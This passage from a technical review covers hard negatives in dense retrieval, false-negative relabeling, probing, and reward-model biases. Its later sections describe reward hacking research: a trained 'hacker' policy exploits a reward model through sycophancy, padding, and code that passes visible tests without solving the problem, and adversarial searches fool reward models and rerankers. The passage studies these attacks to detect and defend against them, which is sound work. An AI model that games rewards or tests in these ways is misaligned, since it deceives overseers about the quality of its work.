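| TriviaQA, passage | 62.0 | 60.3 |

Before the test, Kim and colleagues adapted the system's question encoder to TriviaQA questions while keeping the phrase vectors fixed, so TriviaQA was not entirely new to the system. Hard negatives still reduced accuracy on phrases by 4.3 points, compared with a gain of half a point on Natural Questions.

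### Relabeling false negatives

Kim et al. and Lee et al. both attribute the losses to overfitting, where the retriever adapts too closely to the kind of text in the mined negatives. Label noise is the other main possible explanation. If many negatives are actually relevant, training teaches the retriever to reject good answers.

The usual pattern of gains on MS MARCO and losses on other collections could come from either overfitting or label noise. The MS MARCO test questions have sparse labels, as the training data does, so a retriever that learned to rank unlabeled relevant passages low could score higher on that test and lower on collections with more complete labels.

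Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, measured how common false negatives are among 680,000 questions from seven training datasets. Most questions came with 13 to 25 mined negatives. GPT-4o-mini compared the negatives with the known relevant passages, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, checked every question that GPT-4o-mini flagged. In MS MARCO, 326,301 of 485,823 questions (67 percent) had at least one false negative according to the published counts, although the paper's text gives 56 percent. The share was 33 percent for Natural Questions and 3 percent for SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers. Across all seven datasets, 77 percent of the affected questions had only one or two false negatives.

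The researchers then trained retrievers on the original data, on data without the false negatives, and on data in which the false negatives became additional relevant passages. These are the average nDCG@10 scores on two groups of unseen datasets, with 100 again the maximum:

| Retriever | Test datasets | Original data | False negatives removed | False negatives relabeled as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
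| E5 (110 million parameters) | Seven from BEIR | 42.5 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| E5 | Five from AIR-Bench | 36.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6 billion parameters) | Seven from BEIR | 44.1 | 43.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Five from AIR-Bench | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.5 |

Relabeling helped in all four rows. E5's gain on BEIR came only from unseen datasets. Its average on the other nine fell from 57.3 to 57.0, so wrong labels had apparently hurt it mainly where its training data was less helpful.

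Removing the false negatives helped much less, and for Qwen2.5 it lowered the BEIR average. The extra relevant passages must therefore account for part of the gain, because removal should have brought most of it if the only problem were wrong labels pushing relevant passages away. These extra passages work much like the hard positives in the caption experiments.

GPT-4o's relabeling was noisy. On 670 pairs that people also judged, its agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a question about which of two named magazines was about food, it accepted a passage about a third magazine. Thakur and colleagues also had no comparison with a retriever trained without hard negatives, so their results do not show whether clean hard negatives are better than random ones on new domains.

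### Separating overfitting from label noise

Lee and colleagues looked for overfitting by grouping the BEIR datasets by their similarity to MS MARCO. If the retriever had adapted to MS MARCO text, its scores should fall more on dissimilar datasets. When all parameters were trained, the average score fell by 2.7 points on five similar datasets and 4.2 points on eight dissimilar ones with separate encoders, and by 5.5 and 6.7 points with a shared encoder. With LoRA, it fell by 0.6 points on both groups with separate encoders, and by 4.5 and 7.8 points with a shared encoder.

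Three of the four comparisons fit the prediction, but the evidence is weak. The researchers measured similarity from only 50 documents per dataset, and the group of dissimilar datasets includes Natural Questions, the only dataset where hard negatives had helped the fully trained models.

The smaller losses with LoRA and separate encoders are also consistent with overfitting, since LoRA limits how far training can move a model from its pretrained state. But that limit would also reduce the effect of wrong labels, so this comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

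A more direct test is to remove the label noise and see whether the loss remains. Kim and colleagues had already discarded every negative whose passage contained a known answer, and accuracy on TriviaQA still fell. Their filter must have missed some relevant passages, because it matched only the listed forms of each answer, but the result still makes it less likely that label noise explains the whole loss.

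Dinzinger and colleagues compared random negatives with unfiltered and filtered hard negatives. They trained a retriever on website questions and answers, then tested it on Mr. TyDi, a search benchmark in several languages. Its English score was 29.5 with random negatives and 13.0 with unfiltered hard negatives, which were the four that the cross-encoder ranked highest. On another benchmark, MIRACL, the average over six languages was 40.9 with random negatives and 30.8 with unfiltered ones. Filtering recovered some of the loss, but random negatives remained better overall. The filtered negatives were also easier, because the researchers sampled them from a wide range of scores instead of taking the top four, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the recovery.

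It is also possible to vary which passages serve as negatives while one model supplies all the labels, as Yuksel and colleagues did. They started with an existing method that adapts a retriever to a new collection. A language model writes questions for the collection's documents, and a retriever trained on MS MARCO finds negatives for them. A cross-encoder then scores each relevant document and each negative, and the new retriever learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores:

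$$\ell = \big[(s^+ - s^-) - (t^+ - t^-)\big]^2$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the retriever's scores for the relevant document and the negative, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ are the cross-encoder's. If a supposed negative is just as relevant as the other document, the cross-encoder gives both about the same score. The target difference is then close to zero, so the loss does not push the negative away. This removes much of the harm that false negatives do under an ordinary contrastive loss.

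Yuksel and colleagues changed only the source of the negatives, mining new ones every 30,000 steps with the retriever that was adapting to the collection. The average score on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 46.4 to 47.7, and 13 of the datasets improved. The choice of negatives matters, then, even when a cross-encoder grades them, which supports the view that negatives should come from the kind of text the retriever will search. But the retriever had trained on documents from each test collection, so the gain comes from adaptation to a known domain, not from transfer to an unseen one.

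Both explanations have support. Transfer improved when Thakur and colleagues changed the labels on the same questions and passages. Yuksel and colleagues also improved results in the new domain by changing the passages while keeping the same grader. To measure how much each cause contributes to the loss, researchers would have to train one retriever on random and mined negatives, each with original and corrected labels, and test all four versions on the same unseen collections.

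### Biases that remain

Average scores on new domains do not show which cues a retriever uses. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested individual cues with pairs of passages built from Wikipedia articles. Both passages in a pair contained the answer and differed in one property, and each test had 250 pairs. On average, the retrievers gave higher scores to:

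- the sentence with the answer alone than to the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- a passage with that sentence at the beginning than to one with it further down
- a passage that used the same form of a name as the question than to one with another form, such as "United States" for "US"
- a passage that repeated the name more often

The next test combined several cues that favored the wrong passage. One passage began by repeating the name from the question but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer between two blocks of four unrelated sentences. The table shows how often some of the retrievers preferred the passage with the answer.

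| Retriever | Answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Contriever, before training on MS MARCO | 0.4 |
| Contriever, after training on MS MARCO | 0.8 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4 |
| ColBERT (v2) | 7.6 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0 |

This is a deliberately severe test, and few real passages surround an answer with unrelated text. Still, guessing would give 50 percent.

The two versions of Contriever allow a rough comparison. The first learned from pieces of the same document and random negatives, without labeled questions. Its developers then trained the second on MS MARCO with hard negatives. When everything else was equal, the first version did not favor passages that contained the answer, but the second did, as did the other retrievers trained on MS MARCO. However, the second version still strongly preferred exact name matches, and its preference for early information was among the strongest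 of all the retrievers tested.

Training on MS MARCO also added labeled questions and new text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negatives. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the preference for early information appeared during contrastive pretraining and grew stronger with training on MS MARCO. They attribute the preference for short passages partly to representing each passage as a single vector, in which unrelated sentences dilute the part that answers the question. Harder negatives may not fully correct this dilution.

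The preference for exact matches may persist because developers usually combine hard negatives with in-batch negatives. In the Sydney example, the BM25 negative lowered the weight on word matches by one unit, but the random negative raised it by three. Random negatives lose influence once the retriever scores them low, but by then it has learned that matching words is a good way to reject them. Developers could add passages altered to mislead the retriever, as Tamber and colleagues do in adversarial training, but they would first have to choose which alterations to make.

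## Is a trained-against cue erased or only left unused?

Training can stop a reward model from favoring long answers either by erasing the length cue or by leaving it unused. As before, the model's score is $w^\top h$, where $w$ holds the last layer's weights and $h$ is the hidden representation. Suppose that before this training, extra length shifted $h$ along a unit vector $p$. Training has erased the cue if $h$ no longer changes with length. It has left the cue unused if $h$ still shifts along $p$ but $w^\top p$ is zero, so the shift does not change the score.

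A reward model that has erased length as a cue and one that only leaves it unused would both pass the same test of length bias. But the second could become biased again more easily, because later training on data in which length predicts preference would only have to change the last layer.

### Reading a cue from the activations

Probing is the usual way to look for a cue inside a model. Researchers freeze the model, record its activations on many inputs, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict a property of each input from its activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

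In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on language inference, with and without debiasing methods that use a bias-only model, and then probed it. One probe tested whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Others tested whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, or whether there are negative words such as "never". Half of the examples had the property being tested, so guessing would score 50 percent.

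Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe with enough training data can work a property out for itself. Even on a BERT with random weights, the overlap probe scored 60 percent. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression, which is higher when the probe needs few examples to learn the property. Imagine sending the yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With one, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $q_i$ costs $-\log_2 q_i$ bits. For $n$ labels, the compression is

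$$C = \frac{n}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_i}$$

The training set for the overlap probe on MNLI has 18,542 examples. At a compression of 3.2, their labels take about 5,800 bits to send, and at 4.8 they take about 3,900. The table gives some of the MNLI results. Its HANS columns show accuracy on pairs without entailment, where the overlap heuristics fail.

| BERT model | Compression, overlap | HANS, lexical overlap (%) | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence (%) |
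|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Trained on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| With a product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| With confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| With reweighting | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

"Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible" tested several debiasing methods on BERT models trained on MNLI. Every method improved accuracy on HANS but also made word overlap easier to read from the activations, and stronger reweighting made it easier still. So BERT had not erased the cue. One plausible reason is that a model has to detect high overlap to handle those pairs more cautiously.

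However, readability was only loosely related to behavior. On SNLI, overlap was less readable in two debiased models than in the ordinary one (compression of 4.1 and 4.2, compared with 4.6), yet both did better on HANS. On MNLI, debiasing made negation words slightly more readable even in models that did no better on the hard test examples.

A probe can show that information about a cue is available inside a model, but not that the model's output depends on it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a later layer could extract. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

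### Retraining only the last layer

If a shortcut comes mainly from the last layer's weights, retraining that layer should be enough to fix it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on image classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, tests whether a classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds when the birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. The last column is for images with a plain grey background instead of scenery.

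| Training pictures in which the background matches the bird (%) | Worst group, with scenery (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The classifier in the bottom row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it scored below chance on one group of such pictures. When the background was removed, it recognized birds almost as well as the classifier trained on balanced data. It had the features it needed but gave too much weight to the background. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs may have supplied some of those features.

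A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below, and in training the two halves always agreed on the label. On images where they disagreed, the networks followed the top digit, and accuracy on the worst group was 0 percent. When the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a simple classifier could still identify it from the frozen activations with high accuracy. This shows the main limitation of probing, which is that it can find information the network doesn't use. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit, the classifier could not identify it well.

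Kirichenko and colleagues' repair freezes every layer but the last, then retrains the last on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. It matched or beat far more expensive methods on standard benchmarks. Later work has narrowed the claim in the paper's title:

- Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Selecting features from all layers improved accuracy on the worst groups.
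- Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the repair on medical data and found that the repaired models could still rely on spurious cues.
- Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute the gains mainly to the retraining data. When its groups were as unbalanced as in the original data, retraining the last layer did not help.

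The last result matters most for unseen cues. Developers can balance the retraining data for length because they know to measure it, but cues they have not thought of may stay as unbalanced as before, and the new last layer can learn to rely on them again.

### A length penalty in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues intervened directly on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

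To find a direction for length, they averaged the hidden representations of padded correct answers to mathematics problems, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction $p$ from every representation:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

With a linear last layer, the new score is

$$R' = w^\top h - (w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The first factor in the subtracted term, $w^\top p$, is the weight the last layer puts on length. The second, $p^\top h$, is how strongly length shows up in the representation, which is the kind of information a probe measures. If the reward model does not use the cue, the first factor is zero and removing the direction does not change the score.

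The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Padded correct answer (%) | Padded, after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

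The first two columns measure the overcorrection in newer reward models. DeBERTa seemed able to recognize correct mathematics answers only when they were the long ones. Removing one direction recovered most of the accuracy that three of the four newer models had lost to padding, and it barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. Their representations therefore still encoded length, and length still affected the score.

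Length was also very easy to detect with a linear classifier. Fein and colleagues trained one to tell padded answers from concise ones and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random padded answer above a random concise one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was at least 0.996 in the newer models and 0.837 in DeBERTa. This resembles what Mendelson and Belinkov found in BERT, although the newer reward models also differ from DeBERTa in size and pretraining. Removing one direction lowered the AUC to between 0.51 and 0.66 in the three larger models but only to 0.77 in the smallest, which apparently stores length along several directions.

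The penalty may apply mostly to heavy padding. In another test, each reward model scored 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, and the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (from −0.02 to 0.03). On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, they tended to score longer responses higher, perhaps because longer responses are often better. In *reward-lens* (2026), a Skywork model scored longer answers lower, while another reward model, ArmoRM, was neutral. This is a second sign of overcorrection, but a weak one, because the comparison used only three pairs of answers.

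### Hedging, answer order and new data

Fein and colleagues removed directions for two other cues. One was hedging, which they tested by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points, depending on the reward model. After they removed the hedging direction, the remaining gap was less than 4 points in every model.

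This had a drawback, because a reward model that can answer a question correctly should prefer the right answer without the hedge. On mathematics questions that the larger Qwen-based model could answer, it preferred the direct version 100 percent of the time before removal and 74 percent after. On questions it got wrong, the figure fell from almost 100 to 61 percent. The repaired model still preferred directness more often when it was right, which is desirable, but the preference was much weaker.

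The other cue was the position of the correct answer in a list of options. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 in the Llama-based Skywork model. Across all the multiple-choice tests, removal significantly reduced position bias in three of the five reward models.

The researchers then checked whether the directions worked on other data:

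- Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1 percent before any removal and 69.3 percent after removing length, position and hedging together. The statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, so it could not rule out a small one.
- The length direction came from mathematics answers alone, yet on RewardBench2 it reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, as one would expect when a penalty on length becomes weaker.
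- Removing the hedging direction changed the preferred response in 257 RewardBench2 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.3 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.4.
- When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Almost all of this came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent.

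These results are encouraging for the same cue on new data. Fein and colleagues tested each direction only against its own cue and general accuracy, so the results do not measure transfer between cues, such as whether removing length also reduces a reward model's bias toward hedging or flattery.

### Why sycophancy and style are harder to remove

Removing a direction worked badly for sycophancy. In this test, the user suggests an answer and the reward model chooses among responses. On questions the reward models could answer correctly without a suggestion, they still chose the wrong answer the user suggested 24 to 63 percent of the time.

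Removing a direction for agreement made two models less likely to follow correct suggestions. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the larger Qwen-based model followed wrong suggestions 16.0 percent of the time after removal, down from 36.5 percent. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it followed correct suggestions 16.8 percent of the time, down from 57.0 percent. In mathematics, the Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions more often after removal (88.7 percent, up from 75.6) and correct ones far less often (27.6 percent, down from 96.3).

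Padding adds nothing to a correct answer, so a reward model loses little by ignoring it. Agreeing with the user, however, is a fault only when the user is wrong. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Training data would need to contrast the two cases, using wrong answers that agree with the user as hard negatives and right answers that agree with the user as hard positives.

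Model style is a subtler cue. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing compared with nine others', then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Fein and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to style can't be removed along any single direction because it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

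Their separability test only partially supports this. A linear classifier detected style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, lower than for length in most of the models. Removing one direction reduced the AUC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as far as it fell for length. The evidence that sycophancy resists this kind of repair is much stronger.

### Do length and sycophancy overlap?

According to the one-step calculation for reward models, repairing one cue should affect another to the extent that the model represents the two in overlapping directions. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a language model, the hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model, and trained a detector to recognize the resulting responses from the reward model's hidden representations. They did this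 separately for sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a program passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

A two-dimensional map of the representations placed sycophantic and overlong responses in "nearly identical regions", with code gaming in a separate cluster nearby. The method behind such maps (t-SNE) mainly preserves close neighbors and can distort everything else, so the map is only suggestive. A better test is whether a detector for one exploit recognizes another:

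| Detector trained on | AUC, sycophancy | AUC, length | AUC, code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The detectors for length and sycophancy were nearly interchangeable, but transfer to and from code gaming was weak. Beigi and colleagues then used each detector to lower the reward for suspicious responses while training a new policy.

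| Restraint during training | Sycophancy (%) | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 58.3 | 268 | 48.5 |
| Sycophancy detector | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length detector | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming detector | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |

The penalty in the second row is a useful baseline because it targets no cue. The length detector reduced sycophancy much more than the penalty did, and the sycophancy detector did the same for length. In the comparisons involving code gaming, the detectors reduced the exploits they didn't target by about as much as the penalty did, so those reductions are weak evidence of transfer.

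Some of the sycophancy examples also contained the length cue, which makes this result weaker support for the prediction than it appears. The hacker trained on sycophancy increased its rate of length exploitation from 8.1 to 35.2 percent, so its detector had probably trained on many overlong responses. Training a hacker on length raised sycophancy much less, from 36.2 to 41.8 percent, and the detector for that hacker still transferred.

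The detectors may also have learned to recognize who wrote a response. All the genuine examples came from a preference dataset and all the exploits from the hacker or its earlier versions. Signs of the hacker's writing could carry over between two kinds of prose more easily than from prose to code.

The hackers' behavior did not match the overlap between exploits in the reward model. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy to 58.7 percent, far more than training on length did. What a policy learns depends on its own representations as well as the reward model's, so overlap in the reward model is a poor guide to which exploits will appear together.

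Fein and colleagues put length and sycophancy in different groups, but this doesn't contradict the detector results. They tested agreement with short, fixed answers, which leave little room for length to vary, while Beigi and colleagues used whole responses, where the two can occur together. Beigi and colleagues also kept the reward model frozen. They found that its representations helped a detector recognize both exploits, but they didn't train the reward model itself against one exploit and measure its response to the other.

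A more direct test could use Fein and colleagues' method. If $u$ is the direction in which flattery shifts the representation, removing the length direction $p$ should change the reward for flattery by $-(w^\top p)(p^\top u)$. Researchers could measure both factors on answers matched for length, then remove $p$ and check whether the reward changes by that amount. In a reward model that penalizes length, $w^\top p$ is negative, so if $p^\top u$ is positive, removing $p$ to correct the length penalty would increase the reward for flattery.

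## Do reward models trained against one kind of flaw resist other kinds?

When two cues overlap in a reward model's representations, fixing one might also fix the other, but only a test on repaired models can confirm it. To test this well, researchers need to train a separate reward model against each kind of flaw and test it on all the others. Tamber and colleagues published a grid of such tests in February 2026, covering reward models, dense retrievers and rerankers (cross-encoders that reorder the passages a retriever has found).

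### Families of manipulation

Tamber and colleagues altered texts in four ways:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace words or word fragments. The model's own gradients indicate which replacements are likely to raise its score, so the attacker needs access to the model's parameters.
- Language-model-guided swaps also replace words, but a separate language model proposes replacements that fit the context.
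- Insertions add a sentence that has nothing to do with the rest of the text. Retrievers and rerankers also face a version that inserts the question itself into an irrelevant passage.

The first three are small edits to existing text, so improvement that spreads among them counts as near transfer, and improvement that spreads between edits and insertions as far transfer.

These families describe ways of changing a text rather than the cues a reward model responds to. A search for words that raise the score might find confident words, flattering words or meaningless fragments, depending on the reward model. Resisting one family is therefore not the same as resisting one cue, such as length.

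### A penalty for preferring the altered text

During training, the researchers made a single alteration to each response in a batch and added a penalty whenever the altered version scored higher than the original. For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the full loss amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max\big(0,\; R(x_j,\tilde y_j) - R(x_j,y_j)\big)^2$$

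where $\tilde y_j$ is the altered version of response $y_j$, $M$ is the number of responses in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 1.0 and its altered version scores 1.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.25. If the altered version scores 0.4, the penalty is zero.

Unlike adding bad answers to ordinary preference pairs, the penalty compares a response with an altered copy of itself, so the two have nearly the same content. It also stops once the alteration no longer raises the score, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing down the weight on a cue after that weight has reached zero. The penalty therefore doesn't cause overcorrection, but it doesn't prevent it either, because it doesn't limit how far a reward model can lower the score of altered text.

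The earlier rule about overlap still applies. Suppose that only the last layer changes, that an alteration shifts the representation by $d$, and that it raises the score by $g$. One gradient step on its penalty changes the points for another alteration, with shift $v$, by

$$-2\eta\lambda g\, d^\top v$$

Training on misspellings should thus help against word swaps to the extent that both move the representation in the same direction.

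One of the other training methods slightly shifts the vectors that represent the words in the direction that raises the loss, leaving the words themselves unchanged. Another trains the model to give paraphrases the same score.

### The test and its results

The main reward models started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. Tamber and colleagues kept only prompts on which every model in the comparison ranked the chosen response first before any manipulation.

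For edits and swaps, an automated search altered a rejected response and succeeded if the altered version scored higher than the chosen response. The search scored 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps. The insertion test used no search. It added one unrelated sentence, different from those used in training, to the chosen response and counted any rise in score as a success. Because the criteria differ, a 2 percent success rate for insertions does not mean that reward models resist them better than edits.

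The table gives success rates in percent, so lower is better. The numbers in parentheses are the average steps needed, with a failed search counted as 512 steps.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
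| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Shifted word vectors | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Simple edits and gradient-guided swaps show clear near transfer, since training on either one made the other less successful. A stronger penalty increased the effect. At the strongest setting, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of simple edits to 30.3 percent, about the same as the 29.7 percent reached by training on simple edits themselves. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Strong training on simple edits left gradient-guided swaps successful 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent after training on those swaps.

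None of the training methods used language-model-guided swaps, so these swaps were an unseen kind of flaw for every trained model. Training on simple edits lowered the swaps' success rate only from 99.3 to 96.0 percent. The average number of steps rose from 49 to 71, but much of that rise comes from ten additional failures, each counted as 512 steps. Among successful searches alone, the average rose from about 45 steps to 53, as calculated from the published figures.

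Strong training on gradient-guided swaps helped more. It lowered the success rate of language-model-guided swaps to 89.7 percent and roughly doubled the number of steps a successful search needed, to about 97. Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks hardly changed, at 62.8 percent compared with 63.3 percent for the untreated reward model.

One possible reason for the limited transfer is that simple edits and gradient-guided swaps tend to produce gibberish, while language-model-guided swaps produce more readable text. A reward model could handle the first two by penalizing garbled writing, which would help little against fluent sentences. Some of the swaps may also change the substance of an answer, so part of the rise in score might be deserved. In one printed example, an unsafe response ended up with a line stating that such content is illegal.

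Some of the apparent transfer may also be due to chance. All 16 adversarially trained 3B reward models in the main comparison, including those trained only on paraphrases, did better than the untreated one against language-model-guided swaps. This may be because the untreated model's training run happened to leave it unusually easy to fool. Several runs per setting would show how much chance contributed.

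### Why a high success rate can hide a gain

A search's success rate depends on how long the search may run. Suppose a repair doubles the number of edits needed to fool a reward model, from 45 to 90. With a limit of 512 edits, the search succeeds both before and after the repair, so the success rate shows no improvement. With a limit of 60, it succeeds only before the repair, which makes the repair look complete.

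Tamber and colleagues measured this effect on retrievers, using simple edits and the strongest version of the matching training:

| Search | Success before training (%) | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 versions per step | 72.2 | 9.3 |
| 512 steps, 256 versions per step | 99.7 | 78.0 |

The trained retriever looks almost secure under the smaller search. The larger search still fools it in most cases, but needs far more edits (263 on average, up from 63), so the grid for reward models needs both numbers. A success rate near 97 percent for an unseen family rules out strong protection against an extensive search, but there may still be some protection against a weaker one.

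### Inserted text protected reward models but not rerankers

Training reward models on inserted sentences cut the success rate of insertions from 2.33 to 0.03 percent. It also lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3 to 85.0 percent and made all three kinds of edit take more steps. Since insertions and edits belong to different families, the improvement on edits is the closest thing to far transfer in the grid.

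The same training had no such benefit for rerankers. It cut the success rate of insertions from 21.1 to 0.2 percent, but success rates rose from 94.2 to 96.2 percent for simple edits, from 97.9 to 100 percent for gradient-guided swaps, and from 93.8 to 95.9 percent for language-model-guided swaps. All three also needed slightly fewer steps. In retrievers, the effect on edits was close to zero.

Training on inserted sentences might teach a reward model that text which doesn't belong in an answer makes it worse, and a heavily edited answer contains a lot of such text. A reranker judges whether a passage is relevant, and a passage can stay relevant despite a stray sentence. This would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it. The reranker was also smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters compared to the reward model's 3 billion.

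The reward model result may also be partly chance. Weak paraphrase training lowered the success rate of simple edits to 86.3 percent, almost as far as insertion training did, while medium and strong paraphrase training left it above 92 percent. A gap of 6 points can evidently appear between similar runs. However, insertion training lowered the rate at all three strengths, to 90.3, 85.0 and 84.7 percent, which is evidence for a real effect.

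Transfer in the other direction was weak. Training on simple edits lowered the success rate of insertions in reward models from 2.33 to 1.79 percent but raised it in rerankers from 21.1 to 23.0 percent. Training with shifted word vectors lowered the rate in reward models slightly at medium strength, to 1.99 percent, but raised it to about 4 percent at weak and strong settings.

### Combined training and more preference data

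The combined method shifts the word vectors throughout the batch and randomly applies one of three changes to each response: a simple edit, a gradient-guided swap, or an inserted sentence. In reward models, it matched or beat each specialized method on the family of flaws that method targeted. The repairs conflicted little, whereas in language inference, combining repairs for three cues could backfire. Average accuracy on the two preference benchmarks was 62.9 percent, compared with 63.3 percent without the training. A language model judge also preferred the policies trained with larger, 8B versions of these reward models.

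Training on the combination made the reward model more resistant to the families it included. Language-model-guided swaps, the only family left out, succeeded 97.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than after training on simple edits alone, although they took more steps on average (83 compared with 71).

Ordinary preference data may help more against an unseen family. Tamber and colleagues also tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, to the researchers' knowledge, without adversarial training. One started from the same 3B language model as the reward models in the grid. Simple edits fooled it 57.3 percent of the time, and language-model-guided swaps fooled it 89.7 percent of the time, after 180 steps on average. It resisted the unseen family better than the combined reward model did. This fits the finding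 in language inference that more varied training data helped with several cues at once.

The comparison is rough because the larger dataset may include answers that resemble the manipulated ones. The benefit also varied across the Skywork models. The 8B version was easier to fool than the 3B version in all four tests, and inserting sentences raised its score 2.01 percent of the time, nearly as often as it did for the untreated reward model.

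### Five stylistic cues, each tested on its own repair

Edits and stray sentences are unlike the polished answers that usually mislead a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models' bias toward more typical cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each cue, they looked for preference pairs in which neither answer showed it. One answer is nearly always longer, so for length they compared the two answers' lengths instead. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the cue. Each cue had its own test of 100 questions.

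For the test pairs, GPT-4o added the cue to an answer, then rewrote the result in an additional step to remove the cue. The reward model compared these two versions, both of which contain GPT-4o's rewriting. A reward model could learn from the training pairs only to penalize signs of rewriting, but that would help little on this test, so the improvements are more likely to concern the cues themselves.

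The table shows changes in percentage points. Disagreement is how often the reward model and the majority of human raters preferred different answers.

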